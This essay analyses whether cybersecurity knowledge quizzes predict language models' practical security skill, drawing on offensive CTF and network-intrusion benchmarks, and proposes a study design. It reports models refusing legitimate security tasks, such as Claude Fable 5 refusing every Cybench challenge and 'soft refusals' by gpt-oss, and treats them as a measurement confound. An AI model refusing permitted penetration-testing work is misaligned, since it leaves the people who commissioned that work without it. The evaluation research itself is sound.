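Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models' scores, so a model that leads by half a point gets the same rank as one that leads by thirty.

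### Four models in Meta's report

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses whether CWM, a model for writing and reasoning about code, was safe to release. Meta compared CWM with three other open models on one quiz and three sets of practical tasks. The quiz, WMDP-cyber, has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The practical tasks were the 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in Cybench, 10 machines from the hacking practice site Hack The Box, and 12 private challenges written by Meta.

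| Model | WMDP-cyber (%) | Cybench (solved of 40) | Hack The Box (average % of steps) | Private challenges (solved of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |

The quiz and Hack The Box rank the four models in almost the same order. Only CWM and gpt-oss-120b swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Cybench nearly reverses the quiz order. Qwen3-Coder and CWM tie for second place on Cybench, with a rank of 2.5 each. The models ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the quiz therefore rank 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on Cybench, a correlation of about −0.95. The correlation between the quiz and the private challenges is about −0.45.

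Higher WMDP-cyber scores appear to be a good predictor of better results on one practical benchmark but appear to go with worse results on the other. Results on the two benchmarks, Cybench and Hack The Box, are themselves negatively correlated (−0.63), so no quiz could have predicted both well.

None of these figures is reliable, mainly because there are only four models. If quiz scores were unrelated to practical skill, four models without ties would still show a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction a third of the time. With the tie on Cybench, a result as extreme as −0.95 would occur one time in six.

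The differences between the models are also small. Meta gives each quiz score a 95% margin of about two points, which is too wide to rank Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3-Coder, or CWM against gpt-oss-120b. Swapping the quiz order within both pairs would change the correlation with Cybench from −0.95 to −0.32. On Cybench, the top model solved only four more challenges than the bottom one. Most of the successes came on the 14 challenges classed as easy, and no model solved more than three of the other 26.

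Refusals also complicate the comparison. Sometimes gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy for a Cybench challenge without attempting it. Meta calls these "soft refusals" and suggests they may have contributed to the model's failure on every hard challenge. The model still ranked first on Cybench. But if soft refusals kept it from ranking first on Hack The Box, the correlation there would have been −0.2 without them, instead of 0.8.

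The Hack The Box figure also depends on hints. Meta told the models what types of vulnerability each machine had and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, it received the result of a successful attempt and went on to the next step. Each model had ten attempts, and Meta kept the best result. This setup is closer to answering a series of questions than to working alone, which may be why the results agreed better with the quiz. No model took over any of the ten machines, so the results can't rank them on the complete task.

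Even a much larger comparison of this kind would provide only indirect evidence about standards quizzes, because WMDP-cyber tests knowledge useful to attackers. A model could do well on it without knowing which NIST publication covers passwords or what SHOULD means in an RFC.

### General capability as a common cause

Quiz scores should still predict practical results when models differ widely in general capability. A model that follows long instructions and reasons accurately will usually do better on a quiz and make fewer mistakes when editing a firewall rule. In CSEBenchmark, for example, the models ranked in nearly the same order on factual and procedural questions.

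Statisticians can represent this idea with a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. With a single ability, model *i*'s score on test *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

A model's average score on a test depends on its general capability, how strongly the test responds to that capability, and everything else, including luck and bad questions. Two tests that respond strongly to general capability will rank models similarly even if they have no subject matter in common.

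Psychologists developed statistical models that infer people's abilities from their test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that these can go wrong with language models because size affects scores so strongly. The main "ability" they extract may be little more than the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The same problem affects observational scaling laws, which compress a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and use those to predict its performance on new tasks. These methods also ignore measurement error, so they can count quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

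Kearns proposes a combination in which size influences a model's abilities, and its scores reflect those abilities with some error. On public leaderboard data, this version predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the scaling laws did. The leaderboard consists of general tests, so the study can't show how well any quiz predicts security work. It does suggest checking whether scores on a quiz meant to measure knowledge of standards predict anything that model size does not.

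### One component across 23 tasks

The audit by Berriche and colleagues provides the closest evidence for a general factor in security tests. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of a table's columns that captures the most variation. Across 23 tasks and 10 models, the first component explained 95.25% of the variance, and no other component explained more than would be expected from random numbers. They concluded that most tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones along a single dimension.

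The 23 tasks are questions and short analyses, such as recalling a fact, scoring the severity of a vulnerability or naming the group behind an attack. None of them tests models as agents, so even if one dimension explained every difference between models on these tasks, the models might still differ in other ways when working as agents.

The figure also seems to mean less than the conclusion suggests. Berriche and colleagues describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and they put every column on a common scale. If they did this as described, it gave all ten models the same average before the analysis and removed most of the difference between strong and weak models. The component would then mainly show that the same tasks are hard for different models. For example, GPT-5.4 and Foundation-Sec scored 96.0% and 85.2% on CyberMetric but only 5.0% and 1.7% on a CTIBench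 task about identifying attack techniques.

The published scores show how similarly different tasks rank the models. After the auditors standardised the testing, the rank correlation between CyberMetric and SecBench, another quiz that relies mainly on recall, was 0.98. The correlation between CyberMetric and CTIBench's root-cause task was only 0.36, which would be surprising if one dimension of strength explained 95% of the differences between models.

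Most of the disagreement comes from the four models specialised for security. RedSage ranked eighth on CyberMetric but first on root causes, and Foundation-Sec ranked tenth on CyberMetric and sixth on root causes. Among the other six models, the correlation between the two tasks was 0.94. Six models is a very small sample, but this is what we would expect if general capability made the quiz a good predictor except for models trained for a particular kind of work.

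Subject matter or format probably has some influence too. Across all 253 pairs of tasks, those with more similar questions tended to rank the models more similarly, with a correlation of 0.52. General capability alone would not produce that pattern. Tasks on similar subjects can still rank models differently. CTIBench and AthenaBench both test how well models score vulnerabilities, but they rank only about 29 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order, largely because they grade answers differently.

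### Prediction without any help from the standards

Suppose that a standards quiz has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, that success at security audits has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and that the quiz and the audits have nothing else in common. The correlation between the quiz and the audits will then be

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In this example, knowing the standards does not help models perform the audits, even though that figure would be impressive for an employment test. A history or algebra test equally sensitive to general capability would predict the audit results just as well.

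Now suppose the observed correlation is 0.80. A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains among models of equal general capability:

(0.80 − 0.72) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.31.

This remainder could come from useful knowledge of the standards, an imperfect measure of general capability, or something else that the quiz and the audits share, such as practice at reading formal documents. A correlation of 0.80 looks only slightly better than one of 0.72, so telling these cases apart would take many models.

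If quiz scores predict audit performance only because both reflect general capability, the prediction will fail when a developer trains a small model on NIST documents until its quiz score matches a large model's. If knowledge of the standards does help with audits, that training should also make the small model somewhat better at them.

### Practical tests at the end of 2026

Practical tests are now good enough that nobody needs a quiz to find out whether a model can do many kinds of security work. On 2 December 2026 Cisco released Sec-ACE, an open benchmark of 1,294 challenges. Each challenge gives an agent a goal and an isolated workspace, where it chooses its own tools and works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit (Yang and Karbasi, 2026, *Sec-ACE*). Cisco tested 28 models. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, gives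 the best score in each of the four families of tasks.

| Family | Challenges | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9 |
| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9 |
| Investigation of incidents | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6 |
| Repair of real vulnerabilities | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7 |

On Sec-ACE, GPT-6 Cyber ranks first for attack, Claude Opus 5.5 for investigation and Claude Fable 5.1 for repair. A quiz that gives each model a single score can't reproduce all three rankings. At most it could predict each model's average across the four task families. None of the families covers auditing an organisation against NIST controls or testing a program's conformance to an RFC, so Sec-ACE would need extra tasks before it could be used to validate a standards quiz.

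Grading also varies by task. For attacks and CTF challenges, a program checks for the right string or a completed objective. Investigations have an answer key. For repairs, a language model judges whether each patch fixes the vulnerability by comparing the patch with the vulnerability's published description. Cisco also reports whether a known attack still works and whether the repaired program passes its project's tests, where such checks exist.

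Missing results make it hard to say how closely attack and defence skills are correlated. According to Yang and Karbasi, ten of the 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because the provider refused such tasks or didn't serve them. Those ten models have seven of the eight best defence scores. Any correlation between attack and defence has to leave them out, so it covers a narrower range of defensive skill than the full set.

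Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) show in *Beyond Success Rate* how much refusals can distort a ranking. They tested models on 39 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each, and on BOTS v1, an investigation exercise in which an agent searches an organisation's logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks.

| Model | Cybench solved (%) | Cybench attempts refused (%) | Investigation points (%) |
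|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4 | 0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5 | 9 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2 | 4 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8 | 33 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9 | 0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4 | 91 | 91.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 100 | 88.4 |

The rank correlation between Cybench and the investigation is −0.38. Much of this comes from refusals. Terra solved 77 of the 78 attempts it didn't refuse, and Sol solved all 11 of its own, although those may have been easier challenges. Without the three models that refused at least a third of the time, the correlation is −0.2. The remaining five models are too few for this to be evidence of a real negative relationship, but there is no sign of a strong positive one either.

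Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is used for. A company that needs a penetration tester gets no work from a model that refuses, so 0% is the right score for Claude Fable 5. For a researcher who wants to know whether knowledge leads to skill, the same 0% is a missing result, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can apply what it knows. If a model does well on security quizzes but refuses the practical task, counting the refusal as a failure weakens the correlation between quiz and practical scores.

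The investigation scores may partly reflect memory rather than skill, a problem that also affects published quizzes. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and when Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools, some models could still supply a substantial number of the answers.

### What a drop in scores can and can't show

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combine knowledge tests (CyberMetric, SecEval and parts of CTIBench) with practical exercises. They report that models reached about 70% on the knowledge tests but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in contests where an agent must attack other systems while defending its own, and 22% of the time on challenges involving robots. They conclude that knowledge of cybersecurity does not imply an ability to attack and defend.

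The low practical scores support that conclusion in one sense, because a model's 70% on the quizzes would have been a very poor estimate of the share of contests it would win. But a fall from 70% to 30% doesn't show whether the quizzes rank models correctly. If every model lost 40 points, the order would stay the same and the quizzes would predict it perfectly. Checking this requires comparing the models' ranks on the two kinds of test, not the tests' average difficulty.

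Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also found that performance in the attack-and-defence contests could change by a factor of up to 2.6, depending on how well the model matched the software that turns it into an agent. A quiz usually tests the model without that software, so its score may predict the results of one product but not those of another built on the same model.

### A hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so refusals didn't affect the comparison, unlike on Cybench, where they affected Sol's results.

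Zorz (2026) lists several caveats to the result in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network was small, with no real users and no staff watching for intruders, and the goal was narrow. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still strong evidence of practical skill, because the models had to find their own way through a defended system over many hours.

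Success rates on Zero Energy separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but they are the same for the two Astra models, which differ more in time and cost. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A practical test can therefore still compare models usefully after the success rate has reached 100%, whereas a multiple-choice quiz normally reports only the number of correct answers.

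### Why prediction can fail among the best models

A quiz near its ceiling gives the leading models almost the same score. Chance then has more influence on their order, and the correlation with anything else falls. If *R* is the share of the variation in quiz scores that reflects real differences between the models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √*R*.

Sampling error in the audit's quiz scores only slightly lowers their observed correlation with practical skill. For the ten models in the audit, the standardised CyberMetric scores have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points and a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so their reliability, *R*, is roughly 1 − (1.2/4.0)² = 0.91. A true correlation of 0.80 with practical skill would therefore appear as about 0.76 (0.80 × √0.91). Psychologists use the same relationship in reverse to estimate true correlations from noisy supervisor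 ratings.

The top four models' quiz scores span one percentage point, from 95.2% to 96.2%. If a fifth of the variation in those scores reflected real differences in knowledge, a true correlation of 0.80 between knowledge and practical performance would appear as 0.36. With only four models, the measured correlation could easily be negative.

CyberMetric and SecEval, the two quizzes in the audit most visibly affected by software faults, rank the leading models differently even after the auditors standardised both. The rank correlation between the two quizzes is 0.60 across all ten models, but −0.4 among CyberMetric's top four, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads on CyberMetric and comes last of the four on SecEval. If a quiz's ranking of the leading models doesn't match their ranking on another quiz, there is little reason to expect it to match their ranking on practical work.

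A correlation is harder to detect when practical scores cluster near the bottom, just as it is when quiz scores cluster near the top. The four models in Meta's comparison all solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the Cybench challenges, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of a nearly identical set under different conditions. Including a model that strong, and a few much weaker ones, would have given the comparison a far wider range of skill. Because it covers only models that did poorly on the practical tasks, it can't show whether quiz and practical rankings match among stronger models.

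Quiz scores can therefore predict practical skill well across the full range of models but fail to do so among the best ones. A leading model from 2026 that scores 96% on CyberMetric will almost certainly be better at audits than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that scores 71%, because it is better at nearly everything. But a company choosing a model for difficult work has usually narrowed its choice to several leading ones. These all answer most quiz questions correctly, and are more likely to differ in how persistently they work, how well they use tools, how often they refuse the task and what their developers trained them to do.

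A harder quiz would separate the leading models again and reduce the influence of chance, but it would not measure those other differences. For example, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench challenge before using any tools, so it could have earned full marks on any quiz about attack techniques and still solved none of the challenges.

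## What a study of transfer would have to show

Nobody appears to have tested the same models on both a standards quiz and practical tasks that depend on the clauses quizzed. Gaps like this are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. The reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as designers' suggestions that their tasks better reflected what users want. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

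NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks that fit an objective, running them, and reporting the results. The announcement notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on NIST's research blog, lists as an open question how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks. Anyone who wants to measure transfer from a standards quiz therefore has to design the study, although most of the methods already exist. CTFKnow is a partial precedent because it tested the same hacking facts with and without answer options, but it had no matching practical tasks.

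### Three tests of one clause

The study needs a set of clauses from NIST guidance and RFCs, and three tests of each clause: a quiz item, an open question and a practical task. A rule about email, for example, could be tested in all three ways.

RFC 7208 defines SPF, a system for catching forged email. A company publishes a record of the servers that may send mail in its name, and a receiving mail server checks each message against that record. Some terms in the record make the server look up further records. Under the RFC, the server MUST limit these terms to 10 per check and MUST return a permanent error if there are more. Such terms in the further records also count towards the 10.

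The quiz item could be "Under RFC 7208, how many terms that cause lookups may a mail server process in one SPF check?" The options would be 5, 10, 20 and no limit.

The open question could be: "An SPF record has no spelling mistakes, but mail servers return a permanent error when they check it. Which limit could explain this, and what counts towards it?" A full answer gives the number allowed and says that terms inside included records count towards it.

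In the practical task, a company has hired a newsletter service, news.example, and asks the model to authorise it to send mail. Nothing in the request mentions a limit. The current record is:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:mail.example include:crm.example include:shop.example -all`

The `ip4` term gives a fixed address and needs no lookup. These are the terms that count towards the limit.

| Service | Its own term | Terms inside its record | Total |
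|---|---|---|---|
| mail.example | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| crm.example | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| shop.example | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| news.example (new) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The company now uses 9 of the 10 terms, and the obvious edit, adding `include:news.example`, would bring the total to 11. Its files show that it stopped using crm.example last year, so the model can remove that entry and end up with 8.

A program can check the result by simulating messages. Mail from every current service must pass, and mail from an unlisted address must fail without an error. If the model made the obvious edit, the check on the unlisted address would reach the eleventh term and return an error. Testing an unlisted address also detects edits that let anyone send mail in the company's name.

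The three tests should require the same knowledge of the standard. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) built matched questions of this kind from Korean exams. They listed the knowledge behind each original question, then had GPT-5.5 write new questions that used only that knowledge but required more work to apply it. Without the list, the share of new questions that needed outside knowledge rose from 1.9% to 20.4%.

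Their results also suggest why matching matters. Among three Korean models' wrong answers, the share caused by misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3% to 76.9% on the matched set as the questions required more application. Such failures persisted when the researchers supplied the knowledge. The rise may be this large partly because they screened out questions that a weaker model could answer. Every question was multiple-choice, so the models had to judge a described case rather than, for instance, repair a mail record.

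One quiz item is too few to establish that a model knows a clause. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked when two models learned simple facts, such as capital cities, during training, and tested each fact in six formats, including multiple-choice, open questions and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of the testable cases for the smaller model and 50.3% for the larger one, the model could retrieve a fact in one format but not yet in a second, even though it could already handle the second format in general. Facts learned in formats where the model had to produce the answer usually carried over to the others, but the reverse was less reliable. A study of transfer should therefore use several quiz items and open questions for each clause, and give the open questions more weight.

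### The equation to fit

Most models will know some clauses and not others, and the study can use that variation. With one practical task per clause, the relationship to estimate is

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *βk*ᵢⱼ + *γg*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ.

- *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* succeeds at task *j*. The left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 when the probability is 50% and rises as success becomes more likely.
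- *k*ᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* knows clause *j*, according to the quiz items and open questions, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *g*ᵢ is the model's general capability, measured with tests that have nothing to do with security.
- *u*ᵢ is any other strength or weakness that affects all of the model's practical work, such as skill with tools.
- *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the task.
- *γ* is the effect of general capability, and *β* is the effect of knowing the clause.

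The study is designed to estimate *β*. If *β* is 1, knowing the clause multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% success rate to 73% and a 20% success rate to about 40%. If *β* is close to 0 and *γ* is large, better models succeed more often, but knowing the clause makes little difference.

A stricter version replaces *γg*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ with a separate constant for each model. The estimate of *β* then depends only on whether a model does better on tasks whose clauses it knows than on tasks whose clauses it doesn't, after adjusting for difficulty. Errors in the measure of general capability can't affect that comparison.

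Without the term for clause knowledge, this is close to the simplest form of item response theory, a method for analysing exams. In that form, the log-odds of success are the test-taker's ability minus the problem's difficulty. A percentage score weights every task equally, whereas item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together, so it can compare models that attempted different tasks. It can also help identify faulty quiz items, such as one that strong models miss more often than weak ones, and it can treat *k*ᵢⱼ as a probability, since a model may have guessed.

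*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) applied the method to coding agents and split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for the software that gives it tools and instructions. A study of transfer could estimate both parts, but running every model with the same software is simpler. Differences in testing can change a ranking. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) found that three careful comparisons of algorithms for detecting network intrusions each ranked a different kind of algorithm first, and attributed the conflict to how the studies were set up.

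NIST has published a statistical framework that suits this design. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted similar equations to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. They distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which is harder to estimate precisely. By the same logic, a *β* estimated from 200 clauses chosen for convenience applies only to those clauses. To generalize to NIST guidance and RFCs as a whole, researchers should draw clauses at random from a defined list and allow *β* to differ between them. They should also estimate difficulty from the results. According to NIST's *New Report*, the difficulty levels question writers assigned in one benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

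### Ruling out other explanations

A positive *β* alone doesn't establish transfer. Many administrators have exceeded the SPF limit and asked for help online. A model trained on those discussions may be able to state the limit and repair a record without using the limit to make the repair. The difficulty term accounts for clauses that are familiar to every model, but not for differences in how much each model's training data covers a particular clause. Four controls help to separate transfer from the effects of this exposure.

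Each model attempts each task under three conditions: with no documents, with a folder of standards to search, and with the relevant clause pasted into the request. If pasting in the clause helps only when the model didn't already know it, the model lacked the fact. If it also helps when the model did know it, the model had probably failed to notice that the clause applied. If it helps in neither case, the model has trouble carrying out the task.

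The researchers give the model a copy of the RFC with the limit changed from 10 to 7, and set the simulated mail servers to enforce 7. Removing crm.example leaves 8 terms, which is within the real limit but over the altered one. The model must then cut at least one more term, for example by replacing the entry for shop.example with fixed addresses from the company's files, which brings the total to 6. A model that stops at 8 is probably relying on memory or common practice instead of the text it was given.

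**Using standards published after training.** *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST released on 9 November 2026, defines terms for attacks on AI systems. A model whose training ended earlier cannot have read it. Earlier editions cover much of the same material, so only new or changed passages are suitable. If the earlier model beats chance on quiz items about those passages, it must be using clues in the options or making informed guesses. For practical tasks, researchers could compare how models trained before and after publication handle new requirements. Later models are usually more capable, so the relevant figure is how much more they improve on new requirements than on old ones.

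Training a model on the text of the clauses is the best test of cause and effect. The researchers take a model with downloadable weights, split the clauses at random into two halves, and train one copy of the model on each half. The training material contains the text of the clauses but no worked examples. For each task, one copy has been trained on the relevant clause and the other hasn't, and the copies are otherwise as alike as possible. If knowledge transfers, each copy should improve more on tasks from its own half. Any general benefit from extra training on formal documents should affect both halves equally.

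The main explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Known and unknown clauses, same model | Pasting in the clause | Training on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the clause helps | Better on known clauses | Helps mainly on unknown clauses | Tasks on the trained clauses improve |
| General capability alone matters | No difference | Hardly helps | Tasks on the trained clauses improve no more than others |
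| Practical examples taught both the clause and the skill | Better on known clauses | Hardly helps | Quiz scores rise, but tasks hardly improve |
| Models know the clause but don't notice that it applies | Little difference | Helps on known and unknown clauses | Quiz scores rise, but tasks hardly improve |

Real models will probably identify some rules without prompting and miss others, perhaps identifying the rule about email but missing one about encrypting backups. This variation is another reason to let *β* differ between clauses.

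### How many models and how many clauses

The simplest alternative is to give many models a quiz and a set of practical tasks and then correlate the two scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of models needed is approximately

*n* = 3 + (2.80 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 (*z* = 0.549) requires about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 (*z* = 0.310) requires about 85. Rank correlations require slightly more models. A study of the ten models in the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.79 or higher, and a study of the four in Meta's report could detect only those of about 0.99 or higher.

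A study that adjusts for general capability needs more models, because the remaining correlation is usually smaller and therefore harder to detect. If the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.31 after the adjustment, detecting it takes about 80 models.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when too few models are tested. The researchers compared benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely. With seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also found no clear relationship between safety scores and success at customer-service tasks after adjusting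 for general knowledge. But with about 19 models they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more, so they didn't conclude that there was no relationship.

Even 85 models would provide less evidence than the formula assumes, because many of them are related. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a fifth model from the same family adds less than the first. As a rough guide, if each family has *m* models and *s* is the share of information that any two of them have in common, the effective number is

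*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*s*).

For 85 models in 17 families of five, with *s* = 0.5, this gives 85/3, or about 28. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem by resampling whole developers instead of individual models. With that method, their strongest adjusted correlation, 0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance, had a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

Comparing clauses within each model takes far fewer attempts. If models succeed at 60% of tasks when they know the clause and 45% when they don't, detecting the difference takes about 170 attempts with known clauses and 170 with unknown ones. Ten models attempting 200 tasks each would provide 2,000 attempts, whereas testing 85 models on the same tasks would take 17,000. If the ten models knew half the clauses, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for the repeated use of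 the same models and tasks.

This design works only if there are a reasonable number of clauses that each model hasn't learned. Leading models may have learned nearly all the well-known ones, so researchers would need to start with a large pool of clauses that includes obscure requirements. The comparison also can't show whether a quiz ranks models correctly, and testing that still requires many models.

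The training experiment has a similar problem with clauses the models already know. If training raises the share of clauses known from 60% to 90%, and success on tasks that depend on those clauses rises five points more than on other tasks, each newly learned clause has raised the chance of success by 5/0.30, or about 17 points. But the margin of error grows in the same proportion, from 4.4 points to about 15, even with five models and 200 clauses. Altered clauses avoid this problem because a model would know almost none of them beforehand. If it knows 90% afterwards, the margin is 4.4/0.90, or about 5 points.

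### What would count as transfer

The gain is the increase in a model's success rate, in percentage points, from knowing the clause when the model and the task stay the same. Researchers should set thresholds for the gain before they see results. Otherwise they could easily describe a gain of three points as proof of transfer or as proof of its absence. The following thresholds are one reasonable choice.

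- **Strong transfer:** a gain of at least 15 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.
- **Weak transfer:** a gain of 5 to 15 points, with an interval that excludes zero.
- **No useful transfer:** a gain of less than 5 points, with an interval that rules out a gain of 10 or more.

Any other result leaves the question open. A small study that finds no significant effect does not show that there is none. The 15-point threshold is close to the gain CTFAgent got from searching a collection of hacking facts, which helped it solve 14 more challenges out of 100. A gain of that size would probably justify training on standards, although that also depends on the cost of the training and the value of the work.

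The thresholds should apply separately to the comparison within models and to the training experiment. If the comparison shows strong transfer and the experiment shows none, the most likely reason is that the original training data contained practical examples, and a developer should look for more of those instead of more standards. If the experiment shows strong transfer with altered clauses, the result will be hard to explain by anything other than knowledge of the standards.

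### Cost, disagreement and ageing

Agents are expensive to test. Ge and colleagues report that one run through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, costs $350 to $500 on average, or $0.70 to $1 per task. One attempt per task would not be enough, because agents are inconsistent. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests by several governments, found that two models had mixed results on about half of the InterCode challenges (49% and 57%), solving them on some attempts but not on others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts at each of the 2,000 combinations of model and task would cost about $7,000 to $10,000 at the SWE-bench rate, and each extra condition would cost about as much again. A research group could afford that, but only if the tasks are short.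 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network cost $168, and 10,000 attempts at that price would cost almost $1.7 million.

The experts' time would probably cost more than the computing. If writing and checking the three tests for a clause took one day, 200 clauses would take most of a working year. Language models can draft the tests, but many drafts will be unusable. In Kim and colleagues' project, fewer than a third of the generated questions passed the automated checks, even after revision. A cheaper pilot with 40 clauses could detect a very large effect and would show which tasks were faulty.

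Experts also disagree about what counts as good security work, as the two who labelled policies for PACE did. Tasks like the SPF repair avoid most of this problem because a program checks the result. For audits and written policies, two experts should grade each result without knowing which model produced it or whether that model knew the clause. Their random errors will then tend to make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. If the experts wrongly fail 10% of good results and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones, a true gain of 15 points will appear as 12.

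A study would do better to keep the tasks on which experts disagree and report them separately from the tasks that a program can check. Dropping them all would make the results tidier but narrower, because many would involve a SHOULD or the tailoring of a control, where applying a standard takes the most judgement.

The results will also age quickly. New models may succeed at nearly every task, and the published tasks may end up in their training data. Keeping the tasks private would slow the second problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST keeps test data from developers in one evaluation programme. Researchers can also change the altered clauses for the next round, for example by lowering the limit from 7 to 6 and adjusting the mail servers to match. Once models succeed at nearly every task, researchers can compare time and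 cost instead, as with the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

An effect measured in one generation of models may not hold in the next. Better models may need less remembered detail because they search more reliably, or they may make better use of what they remember. Testing several generations from the same developers would show whether *β* was rising or falling, which would be more useful for planning next year's training than a precise figure for models about to be replaced.
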